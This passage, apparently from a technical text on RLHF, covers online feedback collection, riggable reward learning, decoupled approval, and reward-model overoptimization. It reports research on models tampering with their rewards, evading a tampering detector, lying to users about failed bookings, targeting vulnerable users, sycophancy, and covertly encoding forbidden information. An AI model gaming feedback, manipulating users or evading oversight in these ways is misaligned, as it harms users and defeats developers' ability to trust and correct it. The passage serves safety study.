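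A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the raters. It scored the two responses, and the software then chose one at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for those scores. The same simulator compared the final policies with the starting one. It was much larger than the models being trained, so its preferences, like those of humans, were probably too complex for them to copy exactly. Unlike human raters, though, it answered instantly and was not subject to fatigue or shifting standards.

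All three alternatives did much better than offline training. The information-directed procedure did best, matching offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This measured gain of more than tenfold comes from the whole method, including how it chooses pairs. Continual collection alone accounts for part of the gain, but the size of that part isn't reported.

The paper also projects a thousandfold gain, with one million labels being as effective as a billion. This projection comes from fitting a curve with two adjustable parameters to each method's results and extending both curves, not from an experiment. The offline curve extends from 200,000 labels to a billion, 5,000 times beyond the data, and its formula assumes that the win rate keeps approaching 100%. The tenfold result is well supported for this simulator, but the thousandfold figure depends mostly on the shape of the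 curve.

Continual updating had a problem of its own. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, which Asghari and colleagues call "tanking". A developer could go back to a policy saved before the collapse or use a lower learning rate, but both gave worse final results. The team instead added a small positive number ε to the training signal for each response:

signal = P(this response preferred to the other) − 1/2 + ε

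A positive signal makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the reward model gives one response in a pair a 60% chance of winning, the signals are +0.10 and −0.10 without the extra term. With an illustrative ε of 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08. One plausible reason this helps is that making a response less likely moves probability to other texts, including bad ones that nobody has compared. A slight bias toward what the policy already writes would limit that shift.

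The team also tried updating the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method.

### Why fresh responses help

Fresh responses help even when the human labels stay the same, which seems more surprising than new labels helping. Tang and colleagues trained one group of policies directly on a fixed set of comparisons. For the other group, they trained a preference model on the same comparisons and used it to judge pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. At the same KL divergence from the starting policy, the second group generally did better on all four datasets, and its best policies also beat the first group's best.

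One explanation is coverage, meaning how well the data represent the responses a good policy would write. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates a theorem by Song and colleagues that methods learning only from a fixed set of comparisons need data covering the whole range of possible responses to reach the best policy, while online reinforcement learning can do so with partial coverage. A fixed dataset gives no signal about good responses it lacks, but a policy that keeps generating responses can find them.

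Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how coverage changes during training. If the first batch is large enough, the policy moves closer to the target. Its next responses then resemble the target's more, so comparing them is more informative and the following step is more accurate. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, R how far away the target may be, and ε now the error the developer will accept. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, the numbers of comparisons needed are

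collected once: C / ε²

collected in batches from the current policy: the larger of R² / ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 100,000 comparisons versus about 3,900. The first figure is a worst case, and the proof assumes that the policies belong to a simple class and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Both methods also need on the order of C comparisons before they learn anything reliable, so a developer who splits a small budget into many tiny batches could lose the benefit. In some cases, the theory supports using large batches early, when coverage is poor, and again at the end, when precision matters.

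But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Tang and colleagues saved every pair that an online run had produced, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them. The shuffled data had the same coverage as the online run, but on three of the four datasets the new policy did little better than one trained on the original fixed data. This result doesn't follow from Kim and colleagues' argument, since the shuffled data still included all the informative late pairs. The order seems to matter because a neural network learns in small steps, and a comparison between two responses it would rarely write gives it little useful direction.

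Other tests by Tang and colleagues fit that reading. Pairs written by a finished, high-quality policy were poor training data for the starting policy, while pairs with at least one response from the starting policy worked better. Under a simpler training rule, in which the policy imitates the winner of each pair, the shuffled data did about as well as the online run. Mild shuffling did no harm, so the data apparently only have to be roughly current, which is encouraging for collecting feedback in rounds.

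Fresh responses can still be the wrong ones to compare. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) analyzes a method that favors responses whose advantage over a reference response is uncertain. Suppose reply A is the best and serves as the reference, and the method is unsure how B and C compare with it. The method favors B and C, and because it draws both responses from the current policy, it keeps comparing them with each other. Those comparisons give no information about A. In the paper's three-response example, this has at least a 16% chance of lasting for about 11,000 rounds if the largest possible reward is ten times the weight of the KL penalty. Li and Yan propose drawing one response from the current policy and the other from the previous policy.

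### The case for collecting once

In 2025, Li and Yan observed that most implementations still collected their preference data once. The main reasons are cost and delay. At the rate assumed earlier for email, 67 cents and two minutes per comparison, 200,000 labels cost about $133,000 and 20,000 cost about $13,300, so the online method looks far cheaper. But it can't continue until people have labeled each batch of 64 comparisons. With 64 people working at once, 20,000 labels take 313 batches and more than ten hours, during which expensive hardware sits mostly idle. Leike and colleagues had already worried that supplying relevant feedback in time could cost too much unless the agent helped decide when it was needed.

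A fixed dataset also makes experiments repeatable. Two teams can train on the same comparisons and know that any difference in their results comes from their methods. With online feedback, each policy produces its own data, so every rerun needs new labels. Asghari and colleagues could compare four procedures at this scale because they used a program as the rater.

A developer who collects all feedback before training can test the frozen reward model before any policy trains on it, and can later trace odd behavior to that one model. With continual updates, the reward model that encouraged a habit in week one may no longer exist in week three. Saving regular copies solves much of this problem, and the developer can test the final policy the same way under any schedule. A harder problem with online feedback is that the policy's behavior affects which labels it receives, which could let an agent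 steer its own reward.

Ackermann and colleagues adapted the reward model without collecting new labels. They gave more weight to old comparisons between responses that the current policy is likely to generate, retrained the reward model, and continued training the policy. In summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 63% to 74%, as judged by a larger reward model.

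Much of that gain may have come from another change. After each retraining, the team measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-run test, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The team also damped the weights so strongly that a pair the current policy was a million times as likely to write counted only about 1% more. Reweighting takes little effort to try, but it can't supply judgments that nobody made. If no labeled draft contains four apologies, reweighting the old labels won't reveal that the owner dislikes them.

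Collecting feedback in rounds is probably the best compromise for most projects. Labelers can work at their own pace, each round produces a fixed dataset and a reward model to test, and the comparisons stay roughly current. The email company could divide its 5,000 comparisons into a first round of 2,500 and two later rounds of 1,250 each.

### What the failure looks like in a training run

Developers usually watch the reward model's average score, which rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error in the reward model. Accuracy on held-out comparisons can also mislead. If those comparisons come from the original dataset, they test the reward model on drafts that the policy no longer writes, and a frozen reward model's accuracy on them never changes.

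A better test is to sample pairs of responses from the current policy every so often, have people compare them, and count how often the reward model agrees. With 200 comparisons, the margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a fall in agreement from 75% to 60% would be detectable, but a fall from 75% to 72% would not. The comparisons can then be added to the training data, as long as the next test uses new ones.

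*From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends watching the KL divergence, the reward model's calibration (whether responses it gives a 70% chance of winning do win 70% of the time) and examples with extreme rewards. Checking the extreme examples takes little effort and is often revealing. Someone who reads the twenty highest-scoring emails will notice if they all apologize four times, just as anyone watching the Pong agent would have noticed the endless volleys.

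When feedback is collected throughout training, a fall in the true score can be temporary, because new comparisons can correct it. Ibarz and colleagues also saw such drops with online feedback, when the predicted reward rose and the game score fell, especially with noisy labels. A frozen reward model gets no new comparisons, so if the true score falls, the developer should stop training, return to an earlier copy of the policy and label examples of the new behavior before continuing.

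None of these checks finds errors on responses that the policy never writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training remains limited to what the model produces. Reviewing more drafts provides no feedback on the salary email that the assistant has never written. Off-policy feedback was meant for this kind of case. Leike and colleagues suspected that describing such cases in words would work better than generating realistic examples.

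## Keeping the agent from influencing its own feedback

When people give feedback throughout training, the agent's behavior can affect what they prefer. Suppose an email assistant keeps mentioning in its weekly summaries that customers like firm dates. After a month, the owner starts to prefer drafts that promise dates. The reward model learns the new preference from the owner's sincere comparisons, and the assistant's scores rise, although its emails are worse by the owner's original standard.

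*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives a more sinister example, in which an assistant makes its user dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore to satisfy, so the ratings go up. The paper treats this as the same problem as an agent corrupting the program that computes its reward, since both agents interfere with the process that produces their feedback. In practice, influencing the user is harder to prevent, because no safeguard protects a person's opinions the way a password can protect a file.

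Manipulation is also harder to define. The assistant might show the owner good evidence that vague delivery dates lose customers, and the owner might rightly change their mind. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation. That works in theory, but someone still has to decide which changes of mind count as manipulation.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

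*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when an agent gains by influencing which reward function it learns. The agent learns its reward function while pursuing it and can predict how its actions will affect the learning.

The main example is a child who asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. The answer "banker" leads the child to adopt a reward function that gives 10, while "doctor" leads to one that gives only 1, because rewards are harder to get in that career. The child's only decision is which parent to ask.

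Let h be a complete history, meaning everything the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ assigns each history a probability for each reward function R, written P(R | h, ρ). The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The history appears twice in the inner sum. It determines how well the agent did and which reward function is used to score the result. An agent can therefore raise V by doing better or by causing a reward function that is easier to score well on to be used.

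A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the history merely provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. In symbols, some fixed distribution P(R | μ) satisfies

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if no policy can change the reward function that the agent will learn on average. Writing e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R for the average reward function after history h, the sum

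Σ_h P(h | π) · e(h)

has to be the same for every policy π, and has to stay so from any point in the history onward. If some policy can shift it, the process is *riggable*.

Which of these applies to the child depends on what the parents would say:

- The parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on which career. Asking either one reveals a fact that the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable.
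- Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The chance of hearing "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child still has influence, because if the parents happen to disagree, the choice of parent decides the career.
- The mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the child knows it. Asking the mother guarantees the reward function that pays 10, so the process is riggable.

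An agent can accept a guaranteed loss in order to rig the process. Suppose asking the mother takes 1 point off the reward. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking her lowers the reward by either standard, from 10 to 9 for the banker and from 1 to 0 for the doctor. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, while an agent with any riggable process will accept one for at least some way of reassigning the reward functions.

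An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In one example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that it ends up with a reward for white winning is 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will swap, since losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. An uninfluenceable process rules this out too.

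### Pointless questions and avoided ones

Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move lowers the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives the two reward functions equal weight.

They took the mother's answer as correct and compared two agents. The ordinary agent adopts the answer of whichever parent it asks first. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked.

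| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Reward it expects | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is closer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
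| They agree, on either career | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its reward function changes only after it hears her. So it uses five moves on a pointless question and gets 10 − 0.5 = 9.5. The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money and gets 9.9.

The second row is more worrying. The agent can predict that either parent would say "doctor", which would leave it with the reward function that gives 1. If it never asks, the banker's reward keeps half its weight, so the agent values taking the money at ½ · 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard the money is worth nothing, so the agent's actual reward is −0.1. A manager does much the same thing by not consulting the lawyers because they would say no.

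### What the owner would have said

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general remedy, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence that reward, but one told to maximize the reward that the envelope will contain an hour from now has an incentive to write its own. The remedy is to have the agent maximize the reward that somebody would have written by then if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write in the envelope, but that provides no information about what would otherwise have been there.

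Formally, the designer chooses a default policy π₀, such as walking straight to the mother, and defines

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

Because π₀ is fixed, the right-hand side depends only on the environment, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Freezing the reward model, like using the envelope from an hour ago, prevents the policy from changing it but also prevents anyone from correcting its errors. The counterfactual envelope would allow learning to continue, but it requires knowing what the owner would have preferred next month without the assistant. The agent in the grid had only four possible pairs of answers to consider, whereas no comparable list exists for a person's opinions. The closest practical substitute is probably to collect some labels from similar people who don't use the assistant.

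Armstrong and colleagues also concluded that a learning process that humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The definition of unriggability suggests why, since it requires the expected reward function to be the same for every policy. People who correct an agent respond to what they see, which depends on what the agent does. An assistant that avoids showing the owner its doubtful drafts will receive different corrections from one that shows them all. Avoiding this would mean settling in advance how the agent may learn, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That conflicts with the purpose of online feedback, which is useful because people can respond to behavior that nobody foresaw. Armstrong and colleagues left open whether an "almost unriggable" process could be a good compromise.

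Their results apply in full only to an agent that considers V when it plans. Ordinary reward modeling has no term for how today's email will change next month's reward model, so the incentive to plan ahead is weaker than in the theory. But training can reinforce influence without any planning if an action improves the feedback the agent receives for it.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, addressed this more immediate problem. Their agents learn from approval, a person's judgment of an action that already takes its long-term consequences into account. The agent can then optimize one step at a time. In standard training, the person judges the action that the agent has just taken. If that action corrupts the feedback, the agent never receives an honest judgment of it. Decoupled approval works differently:

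1. In state s, the policy draws an action a and, independently, a second action k.
2. The agent carries out a.
3. The person reports how much they would approve of k in state s, a number written δ(s, k).
4. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is any corruption that a caused.
5. The update changes the probability of k according to that number. Action a gets no credit.

Suppose the assistant can either answer the mail, with an approval of 1, or press a button that adds 10 to whatever score the owner gives, with an approval of 0. It currently does each half the time. In standard training, answering the mail scores 1 and pressing the button scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the assistant learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, the assistant has pressed the button half the time regardless of which action the owner is judging, so both scores rise by 5 on average. Answering the mail then averages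 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing the button averages 0 + 5 = 5, so answering the mail scores higher by 1, the same margin as without the button's added points.

The general proof is short. A policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy in proportion to the feedback, makes this average update:

E[(δ(s, k) + c) · ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k | s)]

The first term on the right is the update that honest feedback would produce. The second splits into a product because c depends on a, and the policy drew a and k independently. Its last factor is zero, since

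E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ_k π(k | s) · ∇log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their total can't change. Individual updates are still noisy, but on average the corruption cancels.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world that stores the agent's feedback in the positions of blocks, so pushing the blocks changes the feedback the agent receives. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

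| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
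| True reward, not stored in blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with a policy gradient matched that rate. Much of the improvement, though, came from learning from approval one step at a time. Without decoupling, agents trained this way still threw a block when they came across one on the way to the apples, but they didn't go looking for blocks. Decoupling eliminated most of the remaining throws.

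The detector caught every tampering episode when the team tested it on a separate agent. But the agent trained against the detector learned to move two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on approval from an unusually good judge, a network that had learned the task from uncorrupted rewards. A person would find the job harder because they would have to judge actions that the agent never takes and whose effects they never see.

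The proof also assumes that the corruption is the same whichever action the person is judging. Uesato and colleagues considered this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback for questions about themselves. Suppose the button adds 10 only when the owner is judging the button. If the assistant presses it half the time, pressing it scores 0 + 5 = 5 on average and answering the mail scores 1, so decoupling no longer helps. If the assistant presses it only 5% of the time, pressing it averages 0.5 and training still discourages it. Uesato and colleagues suspected that some guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough.

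Reward modeling for emails already partly protects the owner's feedback from the assistant's influence, because the owner can compare drafts before the assistant sends either. But the owner still has to read the drafts, and a flattering draft can sway how the owner judges it. Asking about an independently sampled draft instead doesn't help, because that draft could be flattering too.

### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

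Language models have occasionally tampered with their rewards directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a task they had never trained on. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials and under artificial training conditions, but further training did not eliminate the behavior.

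Persuading the person who gives the feedback seems much easier to learn. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The team trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

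Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to please users. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.

In these tests, every simulated user rewarded such behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. So the team repeated the therapy test with a mixed population, in which most users responded well to honest advice and only 2% gave good ratings for harmful encouragement. The model learned to tell the two groups apart by their background descriptions, and it gave harmful encouragement to the vulnerable users while advising the others appropriately. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

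The descriptions portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which may seem to make the task too easy, but the result held when the descriptions differed in other ways. The larger uncertainty is whether real people give feedback like the simulated users, since Williams and colleagues tested no real users, partly for ethical reasons.

The obvious countermeasures worked poorly. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the training set, it barely reduced the harmful behavior in therapy conversations, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of traveling instead, which is harder to notice.

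Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to manipulate than users. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. When users give the feedback, however, the conversation gives the model information about them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a milder form of the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28.

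The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI didn't report the effect of the ratings alone, but said that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift.

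The same preference affected the checks before release. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released it because the users had responded well. If users reward flattery, they will approve of a flattering model both in training and in testing, so a second round of user ratings is hardly an independent check.

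Meta's developers reached a similar view of user ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting. In a small study, these predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, but the team still judged the predictors unsuitable as a direct reward in online training. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up predictor favored long answers over questions. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictor also favored flattery. Meta used the predictors only to help choose training examples.

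### Bias without any persuasion

A model can also skew its feedback just through the mix of answers it offers. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a model to respond to certain prompts with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. But a comparison records only which answer is better, so the reward model learned to favor the word along with the quality. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%.

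When the team selected answers by reward-model score, the same setup amplified brand promotion, sexism and statements favoring the model's own preservation. Decoupled approval would not have helped, because every individual judgment was honest. Reward models from other developers also increased the word's use, even though they didn't favor the word itself, because the better answers still contained it.

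Collecting feedback in rounds eventually reduced the bias. By the fifth round, most of the new pairs had the word in both answers, so those comparisons no longer rewarded it. But answer quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links. In a separate test, biased pairs amplified the bias even when they made up only 5% of the data, so a link in a small part of the data could matter.

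### Does scoring one response at a time help?

One reply to these concerns is that most reward models score a single response. If the assistant isn't rewarded for what happens later, training gives it no reason to shape the owner's opinions over months.

The reply is right about later effects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested it at Google DeepMind on two-step tasks. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave the first step credit for rewards at the second, and the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that bad code could pass. A model trained on the same rewards, but with each step credited only for its own, got a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

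But a model can flatter a user in a single response, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent that. The experiments of Williams and colleagues confirm that one response is enough. Their therapy and political conversations consisted of a single reply, and the model that targeted 2% of users learned to do so from such conversations.

The restriction also has to cover the feedback itself. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, a model summarized a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it. In one version, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from the summary, and the feedback on the summary depended on the result. The model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to that tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step looks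 good to the overseer, and never on how it turned out.

That advice conflicts with a common remedy for flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. A user who regrets an impulsive decision a month later will give a lower rating to the advice that encouraged it. But rewarding satisfaction after a month also rewards anything that changed the user's standards in that time. Which risk is greater probably depends on how well the system can predict and shape a person's opinions over a month.

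Developers have meanwhile moved from optimizing single responses to optimizing whole conversations, with methods that *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys. There is still little evidence that these methods produce slower and subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two, but the training was unstable, so this may only show that their method was too weak. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a counseling model on conversations with simulated users. The reward model's score kept rising while a separate measure of quality first improved and then fell. The counseling model used some of the same tricks as in single-response training, such as asking several questions at once.

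The reply mostly fails for agents that carry out long tasks. A reward at the end of a task gives credit to every earlier step, including any that made the result easier to approve. For example, an email agent rewarded for closing a case might write the summary that the owner uses to judge whether the case is closed. Scoring each step separately would remove that incentive, but the agent would then not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognize. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't think the benefit justified this loss for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring first.

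Even when training scores single responses, the developer may select for longer-term effects. Meta compared versions of its chatbot in seven-day trials and measured how much people used them. If a company keeps the version people used most, it also selects for any effect that version had on their habits during the week.

The email company could watch for this by having regular users and similar people who have never used the assistant compare the same unsent drafts every few months. If the two groups' preferences diverge over time, users may have learned something useful from the assistant, or it may have swayed their preferences without improving their judgment. Someone would have to read the emails to find out which.

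## Measuring how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model

An assistant that never influences its owner's opinions can still exploit mistakes already in the reward model. This is reward gaming, and the email assistant that thanks everyone four times is an example.

Leike and colleagues observed that a better reward model would in principle solve the problem. But they regarded it as a major unsolved question whether anyone could make the reward model good enough, and thought this might be where their method is most likely to fail. One source of error they considered was adversarial inputs, which are crafted to cause errors in a neural network. They pointed out that an agent can only give the reward model inputs that it can bring about through its actions. This hardly restricts a language model, because the response it writes is itself the reward model's input.

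### Loopholes and good surprises

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that no human would have recommended. Move 37 turned the game in AlphaGo's favor, and Leike and colleagues use it as their example of surprising behavior worth keeping. Behavior that exploits a loophole in the reward model can look much the same, because it is also unfamiliar and has a high predicted reward. A filter that rejects all behavior unlike the labeled examples would reject both.

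In Go, the result of the game eventually shows whether a high score was deserved, but email has no rule that settles this. Suppose the assistant starts answering angry customers with one sentence and a phone number, and the reward model scores this far above the usual page of apologies. Perhaps customers do calm down when they can call someone. Or perhaps the few short replies in the training data were compared with terrible long ones. The score could be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires new information, such as the owner's opinion or customers' reactions.

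Some loopholes are probably unavoidable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), attributes them to compression. A person judging an email weighs honesty, tone, the customer's history and much else, and the reward model reduces all of this to one number. Very different emails can therefore get the same score, and training tends to favor the ones that are easiest to produce.

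*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a stricter 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues. Apart from trivial cases, a reward model is safe from hacking only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward does. A learned reward model will hardly ever do that, but a developer can hope to find out how much optimization it can take before the true reward starts to fall.

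### The overoptimization curves

Measuring how far a policy can be optimized against a reward model would take a very large number of human labels, because people would have to check the true reward at many points in every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels and optimized a policy against each one. The gold model then scored each policy's responses.

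The team used two optimization methods, reinforcement learning (mostly without a KL penalty) and best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With each method, the gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept climbing. Overoptimization is the stage at which the two scores move in opposite directions.

The researchers plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is a natural measure of how far the policy has moved. Two formulas fit the results, each with a coefficient α for the early gain per unit of distance and a coefficient β for how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope of the curve to zero gives the distance at which the gold score peaks.

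| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Position of the peak | d = α / (2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Example coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 1, β = 0.4 |
| Peak in the example | 1.25, at 6.25 nats | 1.79, at 20 nats |
| Entire gain lost in the example | at 25 nats | at 148 nats |

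The coefficients are illustrative, and the scores are in standard deviations of the gold score. In this example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score with about 1,400 responses per prompt.

The peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41. A slightly better reward model can therefore support much more optimization, but a small error in estimating β can misplace the predicted peak by just as much.

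The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring, since a larger policy might be expected to find loopholes sooner, but both policies are small by current standards.

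Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same improvement. Some changes to a policy add to the divergence without affecting either score. A safe limit measured with one method therefore doesn't apply to the other.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which train without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows. With GPT-4's judgments used in place of the gold score, the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for the policy's tendency to write longer answers did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

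### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model.

In their model, every possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant. Somebody has compared M pairs, and the policy uses those comparisons to choose a relevant response. Let Δ be the policy's gain, meaning its expected gold reward minus the μ that the starting policy earns. Let K be the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, in nats. Then

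Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where log is the natural logarithm. The fraction p is a rough measure of how well comparisons made for one prompt carry over to others.

The proof establishes two separate limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the divergence. For any quantity f and any two probability distributions P and Q,

E_P[f] ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + log E_Q[e^f]

Let P describe the optimized policy's choices and Q the starting policy's, and set f = t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. The left side is then tΔ. The starting policy chooses without knowing the rewards, so under Q the reward is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

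Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t, and the tightest version, at t = √(2K)/σ, is Δ ≤ σ√(2K).

The other limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Of the compared responses, at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt on average, and the policy can do no better than choose the best of them. The best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an average response.

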